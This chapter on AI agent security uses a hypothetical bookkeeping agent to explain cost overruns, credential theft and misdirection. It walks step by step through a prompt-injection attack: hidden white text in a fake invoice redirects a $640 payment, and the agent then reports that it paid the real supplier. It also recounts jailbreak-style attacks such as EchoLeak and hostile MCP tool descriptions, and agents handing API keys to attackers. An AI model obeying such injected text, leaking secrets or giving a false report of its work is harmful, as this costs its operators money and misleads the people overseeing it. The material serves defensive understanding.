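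In the example, the harness finds Dahl's $640 payment among the pending entries, and the bank confirms that it paid at 10:01, so the agent moves on to the next invoice. If the bank's records don't show the payment yet, the harness sends the request again with the original key, and the bank returns the first result without paying twice.

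## How does an agent run out of money, quota or time?

A restarted agent that repeats its work pays the model provider twice, even if the bank rejects the duplicate payment to the supplier. The bookkeeping agent could lose far more, up to its full $300 a month, if it keeps repeating the same step, if an attacker gives it material designed to be expensive to process, or if a thief copies its key and spends the money on something else.

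### What a loop costs

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than an English word. Models don't retain earlier calls, so the harness normally sends the whole history again at each step. If each step adds k tokens, the model processes k tokens at the first step, 2k at the second and nk at the nth. The total over n steps is k + 2k + … + nk, or k·n(n+1)/2.

Suppose a supplier's website keeps showing "invoice being prepared" and the agent keeps reloading the page. If each attempt adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads all the earlier attempts each time, it reads 40.2 million tokens over 200 attempts. At $4 per million, that costs about $161, over half the $300 monthly budget, not counting the text the model writes. At ten seconds per step, the loop takes 33 minutes. Because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, the agent would exhaust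 the budget at step 274.

Caching makes the loop much cheaper. A provider can store the part of the history that the model has already processed, and several large providers currently charge 90% less when the harness resends it. Only 400,000 of the 40.2 million tokens are new. They cost $1.60 at the full price, and the other 39.8 million cost $15.92 at 40 cents per million, or about $17.50 in total. But a cache may expire after a few minutes without use, so an agent that reloaded the page every ten minutes could still run up the full $161 over nearly a day and a half.

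Retries multiply when several programs each repeat a failed request. Suppose the harness, the MCP server and the software library that contacts the bank each make up to four attempts. One request from the model can then become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to a bank service that is already failing. If each call waits 30 seconds, the agent is stuck for 32 minutes, and an invoice due that evening may go unpaid although the agent has spent almost nothing. The calls also count toward the bank's quota, so the company's other programs may receive 429 errors. If only one of the three retries, the maximum falls from 64 calls to four.

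Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. In the most serious case, one user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. Khan also gathered 47 related entries, such as requests for missing spending limits. Retry loops formed the largest of eight groups, with 27 of the 110 entries, though two raters agreed only moderately on the grouping. In other cases, a component observing an agent read up to 2 million tokens in one call, which would cost $8 at the example's price. In Claude Code, summarising the history, which should save money, became a loop, and one user spent $235 in four days.

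Khan found no case in which a fault was fixed before it had cost at least one user money. This is unsurprising, since people rarely report overruns that were prevented. Khan also chose projects partly because their users had complained about costs, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

### Attacks that make each task expensive

An attacker can run up a company's costs without stealing anything. Security researchers call this denial of wallet. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett used the term in 2021 for attacks on pay-per-use cloud programs, and *Persistent Billable State* (2026) applies it to agents. OWASP ranked "unbounded consumption" tenth in the 2025 edition of its list of security risks for language-model applications and sixth in the August 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) describes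 the new edition as grounded in thousands of real incidents, but we can't tell from the ranking how many of them involved spending.

*Clawdrain* (2026) recounts that early attacks made a model write an extremely long answer to one prompt. A later attack, OverThink, placed difficult decoy problems in documents that the model retrieved, causing long reasoning that the user never saw. Newer attacks keep an agent calling tools, which can be expensive because every tool's reply stays in the history and the model rereads it at each later step. If the bookkeeping agent opens a false invoice with 50,000 tokens of small print at step 10 of a 60-step task, the model reads the small print 50 times. That costs $10 at full price, or about $1.20 with the caching discount.

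In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a hostile MCP server that changed only the text an agent sees, such as tool descriptions and replies. The server led agents through long chains of wordy tool calls before returning the correct result. A search program looked for the wording that raised the cost most while still letting the agent complete its task. Across six models, the attack raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times and produced runs of more than 60,000 tokens. An operator who checked only the results would not have noticed the attack. Limiting the length of each answer would not have helped much, because the cost came from the number of turns.

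The figure of 658 is a maximum, and it is probably that high largely because the undisturbed query cost so little. At $4 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens cost 24 cents. If every invoice cost the bookkeeping company that much instead of five cents, the $300 would cover 1,250 invoices instead of 6,000. That would be a serious loss for a large business but might go unnoticed in a company that receives 100 invoices a month.

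A tool can waste an agent's budget without returning false information. *OverServe* (2026) gives the example of a status tool that accurately reports two version numbers, one for the source data and one for the copy, while both keep changing in the background. In each of two runs, the agent made 42 calls, 38 of them to the status tool. This was 8.4 times the normal number, which implies that five calls would have been enough. A filter that checks the tool's replies for lies or hostile instructions would not detect the problem.

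### The theft of METR's key

A thief with a copy of the key can spend much faster, because his spending is not tied to the agent's tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, lost credits worth about $600,000 this way (METR, 2026). In March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server was deliberately reachable from the internet, but visitors were supposed to sign in with Google. The researcher had built the application largely by instructing an AI, and a flaw in it silently switched off the sign-in, leaving the server open for several days.

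METR suspects that the attacker found the application by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested language models or agents. The attacker then asked an agent for its model provider's API key, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also installed a login key on the server to be able to return. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the stolen API key to run publicly available models.

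METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

- Its staff were used to heavy usage and to strange rate-limit errors, because large evaluations produce both, and many such errors don't reflect high usage at all.
- Its internal dashboard did not show every user the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding the rate limit.
- The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill set a natural ceiling, and METR had no way to put a spending limit on a key of this kind.

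Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the credits were free, so the $600,000 is their commercial value, not money METR lost. METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information. When METR realised the usage was not from an evaluation, it traced the server, shut it down and replaced all the credentials on it. It later added spending alerts to its keys where it could, and now reviews the security of any application a researcher wants to make public.

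The bookkeeping company would notice such a theft more easily. METR's thief used an average of nearly $29,000 a day. At that rate, the company's $300 cap would run out in about 15 minutes, and its agent would stop working. Without a cap, the company's first sign might be the invoice from its model provider.

### An $82,314 bill and its source

News reports about stolen keys often rely on a single post by the victim. In February 2026, a Mexican software firm with three developers reported a Google bill of $82,314.44 for 48 hours of use. One of the developers described it on Reddit under the name RatonVaquero. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* quotes that post. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* took the story from The Register, which got it from the same post. Neither article includes confirmation of the amount from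 Google.

RatonVaquero wrote that the firm normally spent $180 a month and that most of the charges were for Gemini 3 Pro's image and text models. A Google representative indicated that the firm would probably have to pay, citing Google's "Shared Responsibility Model", under which customers must protect their own keys. The developer replied that Google should have frozen an account whose spending had risen about 455-fold. Both have a point. The firm could have guarded its key better, but only Google could see the spending as it happened and stop it. It is unclear how the thief got the key. The reports don't mention an agent, but a thief can spend an agent's model budget in the same way.

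### Alerts and caps

An alert notifies somebody that spending has passed a certain amount, while a hard cap makes the service refuse further requests. Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had a budget of A$10 on his Google Cloud account, but it was only an alert, and he woke up one morning owing A$25,672.86 (about $18,400). By the time the alert reached him, Google had charged A$10,000 to his card, and it charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to support, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*.

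Davies's account had a spending limit, but Google raised it automatically during the attack, to at least ten times the original amount. Google appears to have waived the charges after several days. An automatic rule cannot distinguish an attack from business growth, so increases that are convenient for a growing business are disastrous during an attack. An operator who relies on a cap should find out whether the provider can raise it without asking. A prepaid balance without automatic top-up is often the simplest hard cap.

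Delayed billing data makes alerts even less effective. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum about a $14,000 bill, reports that the charges took ten hours to appear. At the rate in the Mexican case, about $1,700 an hour, a thief could spend $17,000 before the customer saw any charges. Providers can act sooner because they see the requests themselves. Another customer reports in *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* that Google suspended their project shortly after a sudden rise in use, but by then the bill had reached about $6,000.

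### Limits inside the harness

A per-task spending limit in the harness can stop a loop much earlier than a monthly cap would. If processing an invoice normally costs five cents, a $1 limit leaves room for difficult cases and keeps the loss to $1 instead of $161.

Loop detection flags repetition, such as the same tool request with the same arguments five times in a row. It would catch the agent that keeps reloading a page, but it would also stop an agent that is sensibly waiting for a slow payment, and it would miss a loop in which the agent rewords each request. Measuring progress is often more reliable. If the agent has not completed, rejected or reported any invoice in its last 30 steps, the harness can pause it and ask the accountant.

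A circuit breaker stops an agent from repeatedly calling a failing service. After, say, five failures in a row, the harness blocks all requests to the bank for ten minutes, then lets one through as a test. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes. The breaker should count failures across all tasks. Otherwise, the agent could make five attempts for each of 20 waiting invoices. A breaker has little effect on the attack by Zhou and colleagues, because every call in that attack succeeds.

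None of these limits affects a thief, who sends requests directly to the provider and bypasses the harness.

| Control | Agent's own loop | Hostile invoice or tool | Thief with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending alert | Helps if somebody reads it in time | Helps if somebody reads it in time | Often too late |
| Limit per task | Stops it early | Limits each task, but not the number of tasks | No effect |
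| Loop detection | Catches exact repetition | Misses requests that vary | No effect |
| Circuit breaker | Stops repeated failures | Little effect if the calls succeed | No effect |
| Hard cap at the provider | Limits the total | Limits the total | Limits the total |

Many frameworks limit the number of steps an agent can take but not how much it can spend. Khan tested step limits with a budget of about half a cent, and spending on one Anthropic model reached nearly 14 times that amount. Programs that tracked dollars did better, but they checked the total after each call, so they allowed one call too many. A program that estimated each call's maximum cost beforehand and refused any call that might exceed the budget never overspent.

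For a single agent with $300, checking the budget after a call instead of before it makes little difference. The 200th call in the loop above reads 400,000 tokens and costs at most $1.60, so a late check overshoots by about half a percent. Checking beforehand could stop an agent that still had enough money for the next call, because Khan's default estimate set aside four to six times the actual cost. Such estimates can also fail when hidden reasoning is billed, because the usual limit on output may not cover it.

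### Two sub-agents and one permitted purchase

Checking beforehand is not enough when several agents share a limit. Suppose the company allows its agent to buy one label printer for $400, and the agent gives the job to two sub-agents so that they can compare shops:

1. Sub-agent A reads the purchase record, which shows none bought and one allowed.
2. Sub-agent B reads the same record before A has bought anything.
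3. A buys a printer and records the purchase.
4. B, relying on what it read earlier, buys another.

Each sub-agent followed the rule, but the company now has two printers. Atomic reservation prevents this by combining the check and the claim in one uninterruptible database operation, which adds a reservation only if purchases plus reservations are below one. A's operation runs first and adds a reservation, so B's fails. A then buys the printer, and the harness turns the reservation into a purchase. The same method works for money if each agent reserves the most its next call could cost and returns what it doesn't use.

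In Khan's experiment, sub-agents that shared a budget without a lock overspent in all 30 runs, while three coordinated versions never did. One of these was an ordinary counter with a lock, so operators don't need Khan's library to get this protection. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism but give little evidence of how often such overspending happens in practice. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note a similar condition in Bounded Agents, a system that tracks budgets across a session. Its guarantee for combined actions holds only if the system decides on requests one at a time.

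A reservation must also stay in place when a call's result is unclear. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that releases the reservation if it is certain that the call never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, the system charges the maximum. In the printer example, B cannot buy a printer while A's order might still go through. The company could go without a printer for a day, but that costs less than buying two.

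Another method divides the budget beforehand. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for agent programs, an agent that delegates work transfers part of its own budget to the sub-agent. With $10 and two sub-agents, the parent might give each $4 and keep $2. Neither sub-agent can spend the other's share, but one may run out while the other has money left. The framework also needs to reject negative amounts. An early version of Concordat accepted them, so an agent that gave a sub-agent minus $5 would have gained $5 itself.

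### Capped credentials and signed mandates

Payments to suppliers need limits that the bank enforces, because a mistake there costs more than any model call. The bookkeeping agent's limit of $2,000 a day still allows $60,000 in a 30-day month, so a monthly limit is useful too. For purchases from shops, a company can give the agent a virtual card number that works once, at one merchant and up to a fixed amount. A thief who copied the number could spend at most that amount, and nothing once the agent had used it.

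A signed payment mandate is more specific. The accountant uses a cryptographic key to sign a statement such as "up to $640 to Dahl Printing, account ending in 4417, for this invoice, by 30 April". The bank or payment service checks the signature and compares the payment with the terms. If a false note leads the agent to request a payment to another account, the payment fails the check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as announced in September 2025, had one type of mandate for a basket of goods the user had approved and another that set the conditions under which an agent could buy while the user was away.

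The second type of mandate is more convenient but gives less protection. A mandate for "office supplies up to $500", for example, lets the agent choose the shop, and an attacker may influence that choice. A mandate also doesn't protect against an accountant signing for the wrong account number. Like any signed approval, it can be presented more than once, so the payment service still needs an atomic record of what agents have spent under it.

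### When a cap stops the work halfway

A hard cap can cost more than it saves. Suppose the bookkeeping agent reaches its $300 cap with 15 invoices left to pay, each for $640 and with a late fee of 2%. Finishing would cost 75 cents in model use, while stopping would cost $192 in late fees if nobody notices before the due date. The cap may also stop the agent after it makes a payment but before it records it, leaving the company to depend on the payment database described for restarts.

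The harness can avoid most of this by checking before each invoice whether the remaining budget covers the whole task, and the agent should start only if it does. The company can also reserve the last $10 for finishing open work and reporting what remains, and let the accountant approve more money. If each task has a tight limit, the monthly cap can be generous, since a single loop can't use it up. The provider still needs to enforce the monthly cap in case a thief gets the key.

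The cap also lets a flood of false invoices stop the agent for the rest of the month. To limit this, the company could reserve $200 for suppliers already in its records and $100 for messages from unknown senders. A flood from unknown senders would then use up only the $100, and Dahl Printing would still get paid.

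## How are an agent's credentials stolen?

A spending cap limits what a thief can do with the company's model key, but he can steal the key in many ways. METR's thief asked the agent for it. Other thieves have found keys in published code, taken them from developers' machines, or broken into a company that stored tokens for hundreds of customers.

### Where the secrets lie

The bookkeeping agent's secrets are the bank key, the model provider's key and the OAuth tokens for the mailbox. Copies can end up in places the company never planned for.

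| Place | How a secret gets there | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | The MCP server reads the bank key from it when it starts | A developer publishes the file with the code, or malware reads it |
| Environment variable | The harness passes the key to the MCP server this way | Other programs that the server starts usually inherit it |
| Model's context | The agent opens a file that contains the key | The agent repeats it in an answer or sends it to an outsider |
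| Log or chat message | The harness records whole requests, or an employee pastes the key into a support ticket | Anyone who can read the log or ticket can copy it |
| Integration company's store | The company pays an outside firm to manage its connections | One break-in exposes many customers |

OAuth can keep long-lived keys out of configuration files, but many services don't support it. Many MCP tools therefore ask users for API keys, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025). Oliveira and Fiser's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* found that the documentation for about 48% of the MCP servers it reviewed recommended storing credentials insecurely.

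Deleting a published key from the file does not help much, because Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, keeps the old versions. The company has to revoke the key.

Environment variables keep a key out of the code, but malware on the same machine can often read them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) collects five incidents, including one in which malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware also used AI command-line tools already on those machines to search for secrets.

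GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, a later attack of this kind, and found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines. Each secret appeared about nine times on average. About 59% of the machines were servers that build and test code automatically, so protecting only laptops would have left most of the machines exposed.

A secret in the model's context can leak through ordinary text. In another of Ganesan's incidents, the title of a proposed code change led several coding agents to reveal secrets from the systems that ran them. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a version of Claude Code that runs inside GitHub's build system.

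An attacker who takes over a user's chat account may not need a hidden instruction to steal a token. In an experiment by the identity company Okta, control of the account was enough to get the user's agent to expose one. An agent that takes orders through a chat account can't distinguish its owner from an intruder using that account. The token is then only as safe as the chat account, however carefully the company stores it. The experiment shows that this attack is possible but doesn't measure how often criminals use it.

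Credentials can also leak through logs and messages, which are easy to overlook because people don't usually think of them as storage. GitGuardian reports that about 28% of the incidents it studied began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, and that these were 13 percentage points more likely to be critical than leaks found only in code. People often paste a key into such tools during an emergency, when a colleague needs access quickly.

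### What the MCP measurements cover

One often-cited set of figures on MCP credentials comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by Astrix, a company that sells credential management for agents. Skverer collected 5,205 public GitHub repositories and had a language model read the introductory page of each. He reported that 88% of MCP servers require credentials, 53% rely on static keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. Among servers that use API keys, 79% take them from environment variables.

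Ganesan presents the main figures as results for 5,205 servers, but about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages seem to describe roughly 3,600. Skverer also warns that the model probably misjudged some servers, and it could not identify the credential type for 26.4%. Even if all of those used OAuth, OAuth's share would be about 35%, still well below the 53% with static credentials. The figures also date from 2025 and favour popular projects, and an introductory page can't show which credentials people actually use.

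Along with the study, Astrix released a tool that fetches each secret from a protected store when the MCP server starts. This removes the key from the configuration file but puts it in an environment variable, where malware may still find it.

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. The count of valid secrets better indicates the immediate danger, but it probably misses some working keys because software cannot test every kind of secret automatically. GitGuardian says that a team that acts only on secrets it can validate will miss 46% of the critical ones.

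Google API keys made up 19.2% of the valid secrets, and PostgreSQL connection strings made up another 14%, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026). A connection string usually contains the database's address, a user name and a password, so whoever finds it may need nothing else to access the database.

Coding agents may add to the problem. Secrets leaked in 3.2% of changes made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public changes on GitHub. The agent may not have caused the difference, since people who use coding agents may also work on projects that need more keys. GitGuardian also points out that a person still decides whether to publish the change.

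### Why a stolen grant survives a new password

The employee entered her password only when she connected the mailbox, along with a second factor, such as a code from her phone, if the company required one. Refreshing a token requires neither, so a thief who copies the refresh token doesn't need them.

If the harness also needs its own secret to refresh an access token, a thief must steal that secret as well as the refresh token, but may find both in the same place. The thief can also use a stolen access token directly until it expires.

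A thief who has stolen an agent's tokens can keep using them after a password change unless the provider also revokes them. Google revokes tokens that include Gmail access when the password changes, but a token that covers only a calendar or stored files can survive. An employee who changes her password might lock the thief out of her mail but leave him able to read the company's documents. Revoking the authorization grant itself is the reliable remedy.

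Some credentials belong to an application rather than an employee. In October 2026, attackers misused such credentials from ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computer systems. They could enter customers' Microsoft 365 accounts as ConnectWise applications, with no user signing in, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. In one customer's system, the security company Huntress saw an application give itself the highest administrator role. The attackers also added new secrets that would not expire until 2028. Revoking the stolen credential would not have removed those secrets, so a company also has to look for credentials the attackers created.

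### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a sales chatbot that customers connected to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, and sometimes to other services. Its owner, Salesloft, held the OAuth tokens for these connections. Bulletins from Salesloft and Google's threat intelligence group describe the theft as follows:

1. Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. He downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows.
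2. He then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.
3. From 8 August to at least 18 August, he used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. He searched it for further secrets, including Amazon access keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake.
4. On 9 August he used tokens from Drift's e-mail connection to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts.
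5. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce.
6. On 28 August Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

Google estimated that over 700 organisations were potentially affected, but their losses differed. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, confirmed that the attacker had copied its support cases, which contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens. Cloudflare replaced all the tokens and saw no suspicious use of them. Okta reported that somebody had tried to use its stolen token and failed, because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

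The theft did not involve the customers' passwords or second factors, and it did not require a flaw in Salesforce. The first revocation was too narrow because it only ended access to Salesforce. Customers still had to deal with Drift's other connections and with every secret that employees had written into support cases.

### Context.ai and Vercel

The break-in at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, began with one employee's use of an outside AI product. Context.ai offered an "AI Office Suite" whose agents could act in a user's other applications. The two companies' bulletins, published in April 2026, fit together like this:

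1. A Vercel employee signed up for the suite with a company Google account and granted it broad permissions.
2. In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment and shut him out. It later learned that he had probably taken OAuth tokens belonging to some users.
3. An attacker used the employee's token to get into her or his Google Workspace account at Vercel.
4. From there the attacker reached some of Vercel's internal systems and read environment variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive".
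5. Vercel told the affected customers to replace the credentials in those variables.

Vercel stores variables marked "sensitive" in a form that nobody can read back, and it reported no evidence that the attacker had obtained them. But a key left in an ordinary variable was exposed even if the customer had never used Context.ai.

Vercel traced the incident to Context.ai's compromise, while Context.ai pointed out that Vercel was not a corporate customer and that Vercel's settings had allowed an employee to grant such wide access. The incident required both the compromise and the permissive settings. Vercel could have prevented the grant by having an administrator approve each outside application, and Context.ai could have prevented the theft by storing tokens more safely.

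For a small company, an integration firm such as Composio may still protect tokens better than a file on a laptop would. But a thief who breaks into the firm may get every customer's credentials, while one who steals the laptop gets only the bookkeeping company's. The bookkeeping company also depends on the firm to notice and report the theft.

### Routers between the agent and the model

Some operators send requests through a router, a service that forwards them to one or more model providers, often at a lower price. The router decrypts each request before sending it to the provider over a separate connection, so it can read any secret in the context.

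A router can also change the model's reply. If the model requests a payment to Dahl Printing's account ending in 4417, a dishonest router can replace the number with 9920. The harness can't verify the reply because it has no signature from the model provider. It attaches the real bank key and sends the altered payment, so the thief gets the money without seeing the key.

*Your Agent Is Mine*, a 2026 paper, tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones for such behaviour. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into replies. Two routers used triggers that made them harder to detect, so a short test could miss a dishonest router. Seventeen routers touched Amazon credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from one of the researchers' wallets.

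The nine routers that inserted code are about 2% of those tested. The researchers bought the paid routers on online marketplaces and collected the free ones from public communities, so the rate is weak evidence about established cloud companies. For an agent that makes payments, though, saving money on tokens does not justify a 2% chance of choosing a hostile router.

### How fast a leaked key gets used

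In October and November 2026, several security teams reported attacks that used ARTEX, an open-source program for testing a system's defenses against intruders. A person sets a goal, and agents plan the steps and run the tools. ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July, and criminals and state-backed groups soon adopted it. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including Salt Typhoon, known for spying on telecommunications companies.

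Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers had ARTEX search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications and then acted as those applications. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that in one case, the agent was copying data from the victim's Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing secrets, five minutes after the search began. Some of its requests had failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but it fixed the error in about 28 seconds.

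GitGuardian tested only the search for credentials, by hiding nine in a simulated repository. The agent found eight of them in every run in which it investigated. One was an Amazon key that the repository's history showed being added in one change and deleted in the next. The agent began looking for secrets within 13 seconds, even when its instructions asked only for a general security assessment. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test doesn't measure what happens after an agent finds them.

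Amazon has observed the next step using decoys, which are fake servers that record what visitors do. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes one that imitated an MCP server. A visitor that was probably an AI agent took 348 milliseconds to pick out the tool that handed out fake cloud credentials, and it tested the credentials within ten seconds. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. Amazon has only moderate confidence that no person was directing it.

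Half of Amazon's new AI decoy servers now receive a visit within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours two years ago. Clubic calls this visit the first attack, but Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) calls it the first contact, which could be a harmless scan. It is therefore safer to treat the figure as the time strangers take to find a new server than as the time they take to break in.

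Fast attacks predate ARTEX. In November 2025 the security company Sysdig watched an intruder use credentials from publicly readable storage to gain administrator rights in under ten minutes. Security companies choose striking cases to publish, so ten minutes is not a typical time, but it is short enough that a company can't rely on checking its logs every morning.

Owners are much slower. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

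### Attempts and confirmed breaches

The largest numbers in reports about ARTEX usually count attempts, so they help show how widely attackers searched but overstate how many organisations lost something.

| Activity | Attempted or listed | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Use of stolen ConnectWise application credentials | Sign-ins at more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 customers | Huntress counted successful sign-ins at more than 300 by 17 October |
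| Password guessing by the same group | More than 151,000 attempts on 327 accounts | No successes |
| Theft of AI keys observed by Amazon | Hundreds of targets named in the agents' records | Working keys stolen, but not every listed target breached |
| A cryptocurrency campaign studied by Check Point | 292 objectives and 230 reported findings | No money for the attacker |

Even a successful sign-in does not show what the intruder did next. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, most of the group's targeting failed but the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". Some of these intrusions took less than three hours. The FBI has repeated that figure, but its alert only summarised 11 earlier reports, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous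 cybercrime*, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

Attackers' own records can also be wrong. The security company Check Point examined ten ARTEX installations whose databases were open to the public. ARTEX's agents sometimes recorded cryptocurrency thefts that had not happened, because they took a normal reply from a service as proof of success, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). Amazon's list of targets comes from similar records, so Amazon has good reason to be cautious about it.

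### The trade in AI accounts

Amazon obtained those records because the attackers' agents leaked their own context. In a November 2026 Amazon report, CJ Moses explains that from 3 October to 5 November the agents sent decoys requests containing their working memory. The decoys imitated services that provide access to language models, so the agents sent them this information much as an honest operator's agent would send its own to a hostile router.

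The main campaign in the records was a search for model keys. According to Cybernews, the agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, took their keys, checked that each one worked and added it to a shared pool. The agents then used the pooled keys to pay for the model use that the search required. The targets included gateways such as LiteLLM and One API, which companies run to manage access to several models and which may hold keys for all of them.

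In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported that thieves take API keys from poorly protected open-source AI tools, including One API, and resell the access. It also found that Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a custom-built AI for hackers, ran on commercial models, including Google's Gemini.

This market makes even small accounts worth stealing. The bookkeeping company's model key can buy at most $300 of use a month if the provider enforces the cap, which is hardly worth an evening of a person's work. But an agent that checks keys automatically can combine that with thousands of other small balances. The company may first notice a problem when Dahl Printing asks about an unpaid invoice.

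## How can outsiders misdirect an agent that holds valid credentials?

An outsider who wants the bookkeeping company's money doesn't need to steal the bank key, because the agent already uses that key and reads e-mail from anyone. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, a researcher at the security vendor Ox Security says, "The agent already has the permissions it needs." If a message persuades the agent to pay the wrong account, the bank receives a valid request from its own customer.

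An outsider can trick a program into using its own authority for the outsider's purposes, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler that could write to a billing file its users had no permission to change. A user named that file as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

### A hostile invoice, step by step

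Suppose again that Dahl Printing's real account ends in 4417 and an attacker controls one ending in 9920. The attacker can get a payment in a single session, without first planting a note in the agent's memory:

1. The attacker e-mails an invoice for $640 in Dahl's name. White text on the white page says that Dahl's account now ends in 9920, that the accountant has approved the change, and that the agent need not mention it in its report.
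2. The harness fetches the message, and the mail service accepts its access token.
3. The harness extracts the text of the invoice, including the white text, and adds it to the model's context.
4. The model follows the hidden sentences and requests a payment of $640 to the account ending in 9920.
5. The harness finds the amount within its limits, attaches the bank key and sends the request.
6. The bank checks the key and the $2,000 daily limit, and pays the attacker.
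7. The agent reports that it has paid Dahl Printing.

No credential leaked, and every check gave the right answer, but none of them covered who had chosen the account number.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

Database software solves a similar problem by letting a program send a command separately from the values to use in it. If somebody types a command into a customer name field, the database treats it as a name and doesn't run it. Language models have no equivalent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that developers generally have to combine trusted instructions and outside data into one input.

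The harness marks which parts of the input come from the operator, the user or a tool, but these marks are themselves part of the input. The model has only learned from examples to prioritize some parts over others, and unfamiliar wording can make it prioritize the wrong ones. Attackers also imitate the marks or write text that looks like the model's own reasoning.

Even with perfect labels, the bookkeeping agent would still have to act on some of what suppliers write. "Pay within 30 days" and "pay to the account ending in 9920" are both requests from outside the company, but the agent should normally follow only the first. The difference is whether a supplier is allowed to decide the matter by e-mail, which the agent can't learn from either sentence.

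### Where hostile instructions enter

| Entry point | What the outsider controls | Example for the bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and web pages | Text the agent reads while working | A false invoice redirects a payment |
| Tool descriptions and outputs | An MCP server that the company has connected | A currency converter's description tells the agent to send it every invoice |
| Packages and plugins | Code or instructions that the company installs | A skill for filing tax forms includes a step that sends bank statements to a stranger |
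| Other agents | An agent that passes on work or results | A misdirected invoice reader tells the paying agent that the accountant has approved |
| Screens | An image, advertisement or part of a web page | Text too small for a person to read tells the agent which button to click |

A hostile message can misdirect an agent even if nobody opens it. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and files. The attacker sent an employee an e-mail containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the e-mail along with confidential material and put some of that material into the web address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. The instructions got past Microsoft's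 filter for prompt injection because Aim had worded them as if they were for the employee. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

Microsoft's red team found several other attacks like EchoLeak on deployed agents. They began with an outside input and ended in data theft or access to further systems, and they needed no human action once the agent had started. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details such as the names of the agent's tools, which the testers could often get by asking the agent.

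An attacker who controls one of an agent's tools can misuse a service connected through another tool, without having any access to that service. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Invariant Labs connected an agent to a genuine MCP server for WhatsApp and to a hostile one that offered a random fact of the day. The hostile server first gave a harmless description of its tool, then changed it to include instructions for using the WhatsApp tool, and the agent sent the user's message history to the researchers' number. The attack worked because the model reads the descriptions of all its tools in the same context. Approval prompts were little help, since the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool.

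Criminals use installable add-ons as well. Microsoft reports that the marketplace for OpenClaw contained 336 malicious plugins, some of them credential stealers disguised as trading bots. Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Among the agent skills it flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or hostile tool descriptions, and none ran code on installation. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would find little in a skill made up of ordinary sentences, such as a request to send a file somewhere.

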